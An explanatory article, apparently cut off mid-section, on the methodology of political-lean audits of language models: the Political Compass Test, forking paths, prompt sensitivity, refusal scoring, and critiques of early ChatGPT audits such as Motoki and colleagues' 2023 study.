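# Measuring political lean in language models without forking-paths artifacts

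## Political audits of language models and the problem of forking paths

A political audit of a language model gives the model political questions or tasks and scores the answers for lean, which is how far and in which direction they depart from a political midpoint the auditor has stated. Language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word, underlie ChatGPT and its competitors. Auditors usually say lean matters because people now get news summaries and explanations of policy disputes from these systems. The first audits of chatbots appeared around the start of 2023, and most found the models economically left and socially libertarian.

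That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the early auditors also questioned the models in similar ways. An auditor has to choose the questions, the phrasing, the model settings and a rule for scoring the answers, and none of these choices has a single correct option. Different defensible choices can change the size of the lean, the ranking of models and occasionally the direction of the lean.

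Many audits use the Political Compass Test (PCT), a free web questionnaire online since December 2000. It has 62 single-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, count 7 propositions on country and world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian, both on a scale from −10 to +10.

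The PCT is not a scientific instrument. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that there is little documentation of how its makers developed and pretested the propositions, and that some, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", are irrelevant to politics. Auditors still use it, which at least keeps new results comparable with old ones.

### From the question to the headline

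*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) documents a recent PCT audit in enough detail for a reader to follow each step. The audit covered five models: three generations of OpenAI's GPT, plus Mistral Large and Qwen-2.5.

The auditor first chooses the items, the individual questions or propositions in the test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used all 62 PCT propositions in the official English, Spanish and French versions. Faulborn and colleagues wanted better-established items, so they added political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, for a total of 89 statements.

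The prompt comes next. It is the text the model receives, and it may include a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Levy Yeyati and colleagues put only the questionnaire instructions in the system prompt and assigned the model no political identity. They sent each proposition in a separate call with no conversation history, so that one answer could not influence the next. An auditor who pasted the whole questionnaire into one chat would be running a different test.

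The prompt also fixes the form of the answer. A forced-choice prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed answers, while an open-ended prompt lets it write free text, which a person or a program must then classify. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used forced choice, asking for a single integer. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the 12 studies that had given the PCT to language models by February 2024 and found forced choice in 10. The wording of the instruction varied, and some studies did not publish it. In their own trials, Röttger and colleagues used instructions ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a plea that the user would otherwise lose a job.

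Then there is sampling. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose a model puts 55% on "agree" and 45% on "disagree". At temperature 1 it agrees 55% of the time, at 0.5 about 60%, and at zero always, since at zero it takes the likeliest word. An auditor who works at zero will record a near coin-flip as firm agreement. Levy Yeyati and colleagues chose 0.5 and ran everything four times. Their reason was that repeats at zero return essentially the same answer, so that counting them as separate observations would overstate the amount of data. Röttger and colleagues used zero, to make the answers reproducible. Both reasons are fine. (Eight of the 12 studies in the review did not report their generation settings at all.)

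Scoring was easy for Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who planned 3,720 calls, completed 3,712, and threw out one answer that contained no number. Open-ended answers are much harder to score. Faulborn and colleagues asked 11 models about their 89 statements in 30 different ways, three times each, which produced 88,110 responses, nearly all of them free text. They trained a second model to label each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and dropped those it labelled with less than 90% confidence, about a third of the data. This cut-off improved accuracy, but the discarded responses probably include many of the hedged answers, and readers might also want to know whether a model hedges.

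Last, the auditor aggregates the results and writes a headline. Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged over the four runs and applied the PCT weights to get a pair of coordinates for each model in each language. All five models landed left of centre in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 placements were on the libertarian side. However, GPT-3.5 moved from −5.65 on the economic axis in English to −0.87 in French, and between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings of models reversed when the language changed from English. Some of those reversals involved models that were practically tied (GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.064 points apart on the English social axis), so the count somewhat overstates the instability. An auditor could still accurately headline this dataset with either "models lean left" or "the ranking of models depends on the language".

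### One analysis and the analyses that might have been

Statisticians call the problem that so many choices cause "forking paths." A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when that probability is below 5%. This keeps the false positive rate at 5% only if the researcher would have followed the same procedure whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that researchers rarely work that way, even honest ones who run only one test.

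Write *y* for the data and φ for the whole bundle of choices: which cases to drop, how to code the answers, which comparison to make. Gelman and Loken separate four procedures:

- *T(y)*: a single test, the same for any data.
- *T(y; φ)*: one test out of many possible ones, with φ fixed in advance.
- *T(y; φ(y))*: one test, but with choices that depend on the data. Other data would have led to another test.
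- *T(y; φ_best(y))*: many tests, of which the researcher reports the best. This is fishing.

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers mostly do *T(y; φ(y))*, meaning they run one test but make analysis choices, φ, that depend on the data, y. When told this, researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one test. That is true, but it doesn't solve the problem, because they might have run a different test if the data had been different.

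Gelman and Loken illustrate forking paths with a political example. A researcher thinks that context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test, and sets the problems in either health care or the military. If the expected pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could explain it by saying that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, by saying that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide where on a seven-point scale a Democrat begins, and what to do with independents. Given any one dataset, each decision can look like the only sensible one, so the researcher never notices making a choice. But the p-value depends on what would have happened with other data. Gelman (2016) therefore argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that it is not enough to know how many analyses the researchers ran.

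The same thing can happen in an audit before anyone computes a score. An auditor sends the 62 propositions to a chatbot, which mostly replies that an AI has no personal opinions. The auditor adds a line insisting on an answer, the model then picks sides, and the auditor scores the answers once. If the model had answered without that line, the auditor would have published results from the original prompt.

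Röttger and colleagues found that without a forcing instruction, three of the four GPT versions they tested gave no valid PCT answers, and the fourth gave one. With forcing, the GPT-3.5 versions mostly complied, while the GPT-4 versions still gave almost no valid answers. Meta's Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. An auditor who adjusts the prompt until each model complies will therefore end up comparing models that were given different prompts.

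Some choices of this kind are unavoidable, and researchers should disclose them. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) describes a first stage in which nine models replayed the policy choices of 1,991 Chilean participants at three temperatures. The researchers then picked three models for a follow-up experiment based on those results. They call the selection "outcome-informed", which lets readers discount the findings accordingly, and they fixed the design of the follow-up before generating its new responses. Levy Yeyati and colleagues took more care with one of their own choices by checking all 62 items for translation errors before looking at any answers, so the answers could not influence which ten items they flagged.

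### How this differs from p-hacking

In p-hacking, the researcher actually runs many analyses and reports the ones that come out significant. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) deliberately used this freedom to choose among analyses to show that it can produce an impossible result. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, asked for their birth dates, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. The Beatles listeners came out nearly a year and a half younger, with *p* = .040. The students and the data were real, and the statistical test was legitimate.

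Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish for a significant result, not to dishonesty among their fellow psychologists. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance, and had thought it wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

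P-hacking isn't always cynical. It differs from forking paths in that the researcher actually runs the extra analyses. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they ran a single analysis conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, added that it makes little difference whether the freedom lies in the statistics or in preparing the data. This matters a lot for political audits because many of their decisions, such as what counts as a refusal and how confident a classifier must be, come before any statistics.

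### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose a model has no lean whatever, and an auditor runs *k* independent tests for lean, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. One test stays silent with probability 0.95 and all *k* stay silent with probability 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^*k*

For three tests that is 14.3%. For 14 it passes one half, and for 20 it is 64%.

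A specification is one complete set of choices for giving, scoring and analysing a test. Real specifications are not independent. If an auditor scores a batch of answers with the refusals left out, then scores it again with the refusals counted as neutral, the two scores share most of their data, so a fluke in the batch pushes both the same way. In the extreme case, where every specification always gives the same verdict, the false-positive rate stays at 5% no matter how many specifications the auditor tries.

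Simmons and colleagues simulated a study with two outcome measures that correlate at 0.5. Testing each measure and their average produced a false-positive rate of 9.5%, compared with the 14.3% that the formula gives for three independent tests. Correlation between the tests therefore slows the growth in false positives but doesn't stop it. An auditor who can report the economic axis, the social axis or a blend of the two has much the same freedom. When the simulated researcher could also add participants after a first look at the results, choose whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

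These numbers don't carry over directly to language models. The psychology studies were small and noisy, and Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. An auditor can call a model thousands of times and reduce the run-to-run noise as far as the budget allows, but this only makes the score more precise under one specification. If a model really does answer differently when the question says "view" instead of "opinion", more calls will measure that gap more precisely but won't shrink it. The false-positive formula describes chance findings, while the bigger worry in a well-funded audit is that several specifications each give a different stable answer and the reader sees only one of them.

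### Counting the paths in a small audit

Take an audit with modest ambitions. The auditor could defend any of 5 wordings of the question, 2 answer formats (forced choice or open-ended), 3 item sets, 2 temperatures and 2 treatments of refusals:

5 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 specifications

Adding a choice among three languages raises the number of combinations to 360. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, do the same calculation for an ordinary statistical study with four decisions and get 36. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied eight features of how they gave the PCT, including the language and the answer labels, and counted 134,400 combinations for a model assigned a political role.

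Short and colleagues warn that choices which are defensible individually can be indefensible together. One example among the 120 combinations is counting a refusal as neutral on the PCT, which is awkward because the test has no neutral answer. So 120 is an upper limit, and an auditor who wanted to run every sensible combination would first have to remove the others.

Even one seemingly minor scoring choice, such as whether to count refusals, can change how models rank. Suppose two models each get 60 questions. Model A gives 30 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, and declines the other 20. Model B answers every question, 42 left and 18 right. Lean is the number of left-leaning answers minus the number of right-leaning ones, divided by the number of responses counted. Excluding refusals gives A a lean of 0.50 and B a lean of 0.40, so A ranks further left. Counting refusals in the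 denominator lowers A's lean to 0.33 and leaves B's unchanged, so B ranks further left.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B | Further left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20/40 = 0.50 | 24/60 = 0.40 | A |
| Counted as neutral | 20/60 = 0.33 | 24/60 = 0.40 | B |

Neither model changes between the two rows. Faulborn and colleagues keep neutral answers in the denominator and leave out unrelated ones, which is reasonable, but another auditor could reasonably choose differently.

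### Choices that should not matter and choices that change the measurement

The 120 specifications measure more than one quantity, because some of the choices that separate them change what the auditor is measuring. Answering a survey and writing an essay on request are different behaviours, and a model could lean in one and not in the other without any measurement error. Other choices should not affect the score. If an auditor swaps a word for its synonym, or lists "strongly agree" first instead of last, the question is still the same, and any change in the score is measurement error.

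Röttger and colleagues varied both the prompt wording and the answer format on the same propositions. When they asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, how it "perceives" a proposition instead of asking for its "perspective", its position on the Political Compass Test moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), where the first number is economic and the second social. This counts against the test, because nobody has a theory of why those two words should elicit different politics. They then replaced the multiple-choice question with a request for free text that takes a clear stance. Mistral went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 19. Neither model made the opposite switch on any proposition. This second result is much less clearly a fault, because the better format depends on the purpose of the audit. Free text is relevant to concerns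 about chatbots ghost-writing opinion pieces, but researchers comparing models with human survey respondents may still prefer multiple choice.

A model's preference for answers in a particular position can be mistaken for a political lean. Debevc and colleagues worked out the scores of a model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option, which is "strongly disagree" in the standard order. It scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which would be interpreted as a marked authoritarian lean.

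Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, drew a similar distinction for data analysis in general. They separate decisions whose alternatives are equivalent for practical purposes, decisions whose alternatives are not, and decisions where nobody yet knows whether they are. They focus on multiverse analysis, which means running and reporting all reasonable specifications instead of one. Suppose a researcher treats five two-way decisions as arbitrary when each had one clearly better option. Only one of the resulting 32 specifications, about 3%, is the analysis the researcher should have run, so an average over all 32 is close to meaningless.

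The choice among five wordings is the only one in the 120-path audit that clearly should not matter, so an auditor can justifiably average over them. That leaves 24 combinations of answer format, item set, temperature and refusal rule. Changing the answer format changes what the audit measures. So does changing the item set when the sets cover different issues, though two questionnaires meant to measure economic left-right lean should roughly agree. Temperature and refusal rules are harder to classify. Dropping refusals measures the lean of the answers a model gives, while counting them as neutral measures something closer to what a user would encounter.

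Language is also an uncertain case. A change from English to Spanish alters both the language and the particular translation, and only the translation is a choice that clearly should not matter. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested whether the shifts would persist under a different translation, though they do not claim to separate the two effects. They gave the models new Spanish and French versions, machine-translated from the English questionnaire. Of the 13 language shifts that had held up in the main audit when the items were resampled, 12 kept their direction and held up again. The thirteenth, Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, shrank from −1.72 to −1.19 and no longer held up under resampling.

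## The Political Compass Test given to ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. David Rozado posted one of the first political audits of the chatbot on a blog in December 2022 and expanded it into a journal article, *The political biases of ChatGPT* (2023). Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them placed its answers on the left. In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte followed with *The political ideology of conversational AI*. They mainly used Dutch and German voting advice applications, questionnaires that match voters to parties, and added the Political Compass Test. They described ChatGPT as pro-environmental and left-libertarian.

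Two audits with different questions reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence for those conclusions, but neither did much to check whether the results depended on how the questions were asked. Röttger and colleagues' review of this literature found that Rozado ended every prompt with "please choose one of the following". Hartmann and colleagues rewrote the Political Compass Test in five ways, for instance in more formal language, and ran each version once. GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, stayed left-libertarian throughout but scored much closer to the centre when they negated the propositions. This may be because the model tends to agree with propositions whatever they say, and so doesn't always reverse its answer when a proposition is reversed, as a model with settled views should. With only one run per version, the shift could also be chance.

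### ChatGPT compared with its own partisans

The Washington Post, Forbes and Politico all covered *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023). Motoki and colleagues took the randomness of model output more seriously than most auditors did at the time. To avoid relying on the PCT's doubtful scoring, they had ChatGPT answer the 62 propositions as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, then compared the answers. If the default answers tracked the Democrat's and not the Republican's, the model leaned Democratic, wherever it landed on the compass. This method works even if the propositions don't form a good scale, as long as they divide the parties.

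Motoki and colleagues coded the answers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). They ran the questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, which they chose partly because ChatGPT, when asked, gave it as its default. They shuffled the propositions each time because earlier questions can influence later answers. They then used a bootstrap to estimate how much the average answer to each proposition would vary if someone repeated the experiment. This meant drawing 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some answers could come up more than once and others not at all. They averaged the drawn answers and repeated the process 1,000 times.

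That left one average per proposition for each role. Motoki and colleagues fitted a straight line through the 62 points:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan answer + error

When both sets of answers are standardised, the slope β₁ is the correlation between them. +1 means that they rise and fall together, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions. The default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democrat's and −0.12 with the Republican's, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.97 with a Lula supporter's answers in a Brazilian version and 0.98 with a Labour supporter's in a British one.

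Several further checks came out as hoped. ChatGPT's answers as a radical Republican correlated with its default answers at −0.86, so it did answer differently for a moderate and an extremist. On non-political questions, such as whether people prefer to watch films at home, its answers as a Democrat and as a Republican both matched the default. This is evidence that the word "Democrat" does not by itself produce closer agreement with the default.

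The bootstrap showed how precise the average scores were but did not correct them, because the average of 1,000 resampled averages is almost exactly the original average. It also couldn't detect errors shared by all 100 runs, such as any caused by the prompt they had in common. Repeating the test was still useful because the answers varied between runs. On the proposition that globalisation should serve humanity rather than corporations, the default answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Individual runs of a single persona sometimes landed on opposite sides of an axis, so an auditor who ran the test only once, as many did, could have gotten either result.

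The comparison with partisans is harder to defend. When the model answered as an average Republican, it agreed less that "The rich are too highly taxed" (1.06) than when it answered as an average Democrat (1.50). It also agreed more strongly as the Republican (2.41) than as the Democrat (2.01) that globalisation should serve humanity. A weak correlation with these Republican answers is therefore poor evidence of how far the model is from actual Republicans.

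Motoki and colleagues were also inconsistent about what neutrality would look like. They expected an unbiased model to correlate with neither party on the main test, but equally with both on the non-political questions. The second standard makes more sense for the main test too, because Democrats and Republicans presumably agree about some PCT propositions, such as the one on astrology. The model fails both standards by a wide margin, so the choice between them matters less than the quality of the personas.

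### Which model, which prompt, and how many refusals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, responded in August 2023 with *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They first objected that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that OpenAI offered to programmers, instead of ChatGPT. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, had announced that the research used version 3.5. Motoki and colleagues justified their choice by saying that ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003.

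That approximation is poor here, though it would be reasonable for many purposes. OpenAI had said in February 2023 that the workers who trained ChatGPT taught it to decline when users asked for its opinion on controversial political questions. The two models therefore probably differed in the behaviour the audit measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 propositions to ChatGPT. With GPT-4, it declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered 5 directly. With GPT-3.5, which most people were using because it was free, it declined on 33 and answered 24 directly. In the remaining cases, it said that it had no personal opinions and then offered a view anyway. The test was small, and it counted an answer as a refusal if it only reported what a third party, such as economists, thinks or what people generally accept. A user who reads that most economists favour free trade has arguably received an answer.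 Even so, the results differ sharply from those in *More human than human*, where text-davinci-003 never declined.

The prompt probably explains much of that difference. Motoki and colleagues pasted all the propositions into one message and asked for a list with four entries per line: the proposition, the model's own choice, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's. This always worked. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor guess that OpenAI trained its models to comply with requests for a rigid output format because people who make them are usually feeding the result into another program, which could otherwise break. When Narayanan and Kapoor merely told ChatGPT to pick a multiple-choice option, both versions gave direct answers about 80% of the time.

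The four-entry format also means that the "default" answers were not true defaults, because the model produced them in a message that had already mentioned both parties. The study's tables suggest that this affected the answers. The default answer to "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong" averaged 1.42 in the American version, 1.07 in the Brazilian one and 0.87 in the British one, although the proposition and the model were the same. With 100 answers in each version, the gap between the American and British averages is about six standard errors, far too large for chance. Motoki and colleagues noticed that the default averages differed between versions and took this as a further reason to bootstrap. Collecting the default answers separately would have been a better response.

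Colin Fraser, another critic, found a more serious problem by swapping the order of the parties. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes his posts, which report that ChatGPT's answers agreed with the Democrat more often only when the prompt mentioned the Democrat first, and that they agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time. The published prompt always put the Democrat first. A model that writes one entry after another could easily copy its own choice into the next column, which was the Democrat's. Fraser tested ChatGPT, so his result doesn't prove that text-davinci-003 would also have switched sides. But it does mean that the 0.96 correlation could largely reflect column order, since Motoki and colleagues shuffled the propositions but not the parties.

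Narayanan and Kapoor seem right to conclude that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to its users, but that this study provides little evidence that it does.

### What the authors said afterwards

No point-by-point reply seems to exist. Victor Rangel, one of the three authors (listed as Rodrigues in the 2023 paper), made general remarks to the news site Cointelegraph, which VOI relays in *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers That Claim ChatGPT Has Left Political Bias*. Rangel acknowledged that critics might think the questions were leading or the results random, and the authors stressed that their paper was not the last word. None of these remarks are about the choice of model.

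Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel responded more fully in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), a new study that switched to GPT-4 and replaced the imaginary partisans with real ones from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. They collected 200 rounds of answers and conceded that the earlier paper had never shown how many rounds were enough. The averages settled at about 100 rounds, so the earlier paper had used enough. When GPT-4 played an average American, its answers followed those of left-wing respondents with a slope of 0.75. For the actual average American, the slope was 0.45.

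This fixes the standard of comparison, but the study now measures how well GPT-4 predicts the public, because the model answers as an average American and never as itself. A model could misjudge the public and still show no lean when it answers as itself. The comparison also uses only 19 questions. The two slopes differ by about 1.7 standard errors if they are treated as independent estimates, which is only roughly true, so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive.

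The same paper addresses the objection that people don't give chatbots questionnaires. Motoki and colleagues had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the survey's themes from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, then measured whether the average text was closer to the left-wing or the right-wing one. It was closer to the left-wing text on most themes, but closer to the right-wing text on American military supremacy. Motoki and colleagues had reported a "strong and systematic" bias in 2023, but now reported that its direction depended on the topic.

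### Twelve studies and their robustness checks

The complaint about realism had come from Röttger and colleagues, who published a review and experiments in 2024. They found 57 articles that mention the political compass alongside language models, 12 of which had given a model the PCT. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model. So the apparent consensus of early 2024 was largely about one family of models.

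Eight of the studies didn't report their generation settings. Röttger and colleagues judged from the descriptions that six of these had very likely left the temperature at a default above zero and asked each question only once. If so, their results rest on one sampled answer per question, which Motoki and colleagues had shown to be unreliable.

Only three of the 12 did any robustness testing beyond repeating the same prompt. Hartmann and colleagues tested their five variants, Motoki and colleagues their 100 orders, and Feng and colleagues (2023) six paraphrases of the prompt and six of each proposition. Feng and colleagues found that stability varied between models and that GPT-3.5 was the most stable, which briefly looked reassuring for a literature built on GPT-3.5.

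Without an order to choose, the GPT models gave Röttger and colleagues almost no valid answers, as the previous section described. Some open models complied more often. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave valid answers to 45% of the propositions, and the two versions of Mistral 7B to 76% and 71%. Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the invalid answers, and few turned out to be flat refusals:

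- 95% said that the model couldn't express an opinion.
- 63% went on to argue both sides.
- 22% argued one side only.
- 6% declined to provide any answer.

The 22% are awkward for everyone. Those answers contain political content that a user would read, yet an audit that accepts only the PCT's four labels discards them. (How to score refusals is a matter for the later section on reporting rules.)

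Taken together, the studies show how much the answer rate alone depends on the prompt:

| Study | Model | How the auditors asked | Propositions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Snake Oil | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Directly | 24 of 62 |
| AI Snake Oil | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | Directly | 5 of 62 |
| AI Snake Oil | Both | With an order to pick an option | About 80% |
| Motoki and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | All propositions in one formatted list | All |
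| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-3.5, two versions | Options listed, no order to choose | 0 and 1 of 62 |
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-3.5, two versions | With an order to choose | At least 81% |
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4, two versions | With an order to choose | Almost none |

The results in the GPT-4 rows differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor got direct answers about 80% of the time by insisting on a choice, while Röttger and colleagues got almost none five months later. The two groups worded their prompts differently and probably used different versions of GPT-4, and nobody can now say which difference was responsible.

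### How far a synonym moved the score

Next, Röttger and colleagues reworded only the opening question and kept the propositions and answer options constant. They wrote ten versions with the same meaning, such as "What is your view on" and "State your opinion on". They tested the two models that complied best, Mistral 7B and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using a prompt in which the user would lose a job if the model didn't answer, because that prompt nearly always got an answer.

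When asked how it "perceives" the propositions, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. The distance between those two points is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT's own chart for the 2020 election. That comparison is a little unfair, because the chart puts Biden and Trump less than about three points apart on axes 20 points long. But a 2.5-point shift on the social axis is still large, and it came from a change in wording that should not affect the score.

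The scoring rule explains how so small a change could do this. Each answer to a proposition carries a weight, and the version of the rule that Motoki and colleagues used adds up the weights and rescales them:

economic score = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

Of the 62 propositions, 18 count towards the economic axis, 43 count towards the social axis, and one counts towards neither. "Agree" has a weight of zero on all of them. On the economic propositions, "disagree" has a weight of 4 to 8 points, positive or negative depending on which way the proposition leans. One switch between "agree" and "disagree" therefore moves the economic score by half a point to a full point. Two or three switches in the same direction are enough to produce GPT-3.5's economic shift of 1.7, while the social shift needs about ten.

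Individual answers changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts" but disagreed when prompted for its "view".

Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, where both scores are negative, under all ten wordings. Röttger and colleagues mention this only in passing. If the wording had produced the lean, some of the 20 placements should have fallen on the right or on the authoritarian side. The wording did change the size of the lean. An auditor who reported "left of centre and libertarian" would have been correct under every wording, but a score of "−3.2" or a ranking of GPT-3.5 against a close competitor would have depended on which wording the auditor happened to use.

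This finding covers only two models and rewordings of one forced-choice question at temperature zero. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis, only two or three answers from the midpoint, so its place on the left was less secure than ten results in a row on that side suggest.

### Essays instead of tick-boxes

In the last experiment, which used free-text responses, GPT-3.5 switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. The prompts asked for texts such as a personal blog post or a podcast contribution. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts, so classification error can't explain many of the switches.

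Röttger and colleagues describe the new answers as generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. They report that 67% of GPT-3.5's economic changes and 70% of Mistral's went from left to right. They also report that 85% of GPT-3.5's social changes and 69% of Mistral's went towards the libertarian side.

These percentages come from very few cases. With 19 and 23 changes in total, they fit 4 out of 6 and 7 out of 10 economic changes, and 11 and 9 out of 13 social ones. A simpler explanation than ideology is also available. Suppose that a model just becomes more inclined to disagree when it writes essays. Of the 43 social propositions, 31 take the authoritarian side, so disagreeing usually counts as libertarian. The economic propositions divide evenly, nine on each side, but a left-leaning model starts out agreeing mostly with the left-wing ones, and if it turns against some of those its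 score moves right. A general habit of disagreement would produce both shifts. Röttger and colleagues themselves suspect such a habit, although they bring it up to explain why the essays looked slightly more stable than the multiple-choice answers. (They were still unstable: GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across essay prompts on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.)

The essays therefore weaken the left-libertarian result without overturning it. Röttger and colleagues show that the models stayed in that quadrant across the multiple-choice rewordings, but they don't show this for other formats. The essays moved both models towards the midpoint on economics, so the models might not have stayed in the quadrant in every format.

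### Keeping only the answers that hold up

Another way to handle unstable answers is to test each one and discard those that fail. Ceron, Falk and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), did this with 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. For every statement they prepared three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They also varied the instruction, swapped the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. A model's answer to a statement passed only if the model kept the same position across all these variations, which meant reversing its answer when the statement's meaning was reversed. The negations were useful because a model that agrees with everything would pass every paraphrase test.

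Among models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were more reliable. On the statements that passed, the larger models were closer to left-leaning parties overall. They favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which Ceron and colleagues class as right-wing. They had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy.

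A leftward lean appeared again with better questions and much stricter checks, so the early audits' finding was probably not just a product of the PCT or of careless prompting. But their "libertarian" label doesn't fit well with models that side with the parties of law and order. The PCT's social axis adds together answers about sex, religion, child-rearing and criminal punishment, so liberal answers on some of these can hide conservative answers on others. Ceron and colleagues reserve the word "worldview" for a stance that is consistent across issues as well as wordings, and the models they tested didn't have one.

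Their filter has two drawbacks. It keeps a separate set of statements for each model, so two models' scores can differ partly because the statements differ. It also excludes answers that users would still get if they asked about the discarded statements.

### Local claims

Based on their results, Röttger and colleagues recommended that auditors test models in the way people are likely to use them, run extensive robustness checks, and make "local rather than global claims". "ChatGPT is left-wing" is a global claim. The evidence supports a local claim, such as that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, at temperature zero and under a prompt that forces a choice, lands in the left-libertarian quadrant of the PCT under ten wordings of the question.

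Their reason involves more than statistical uncertainty, because calling a person left-wing assumes fairly stable views behind the person's answers. On some propositions, the models answered the same way however the researchers asked, which is consistent with that assumption. On others, changing the prompt was more like drawing a new respondent from a crowd. A single overall label combines both kinds of answers. Röttger and colleagues therefore place the models somewhere between a stable persona and a collection of characters, and they thought it plausible that later models would be more consistent.

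The advice can go too far, because someone deciding whether to put a chatbot in a school wants to know how it will behave in general, and a list of narrow findings doesn't settle that. Röttger and colleagues accept that consistent results across a large and varied set of tests could support a broader claim, although no number of tests could guarantee a model's behaviour. By that standard, the evidence up to 2024 supports the modest generalisation that chatbots of that period usually came out left of centre on questionnaires when auditors made them answer. It doesn't support putting a number on that lean, and it reveals much less about what ordinary users read.

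Even that generalisation is about models their developers have since superseded: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, the early versions of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. None of the coordinates in these studies describes a current chatbot. The methodological problem remains. Röttger and colleagues mostly changed one feature of the prompt at a time, which left open how the choices combine. Later auditors addressed this by testing many specifications at once.

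## One questionnaire given in 300 different ways

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues published an audit that changed eight features of the test at once. They tested four models from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These models came out in 2025 and are much smaller than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the audit is more useful as evidence about the PCT than for the models' coordinates.

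Six of the features were the language (14 options), the introduction to the test (none, or one of five), the wording of the instruction (five), whether the proposition or the answer options came first, the symbols marking the options, such as capital letters or numbers (four), and the order of options and symbols (four). Together, these six allow 13,440 combinations. The other two features were the length and wording of a persona, a political role that the prompt assigns to the model. Each model took the test with no persona, with a persona for each corner of the compass, and with a centrist persona. Debevc and colleagues also ran every model at three levels of numerical precision, because people often compress open models to run them on cheaper computers. Compression made little difference to the larger models.

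### Choosing the 300

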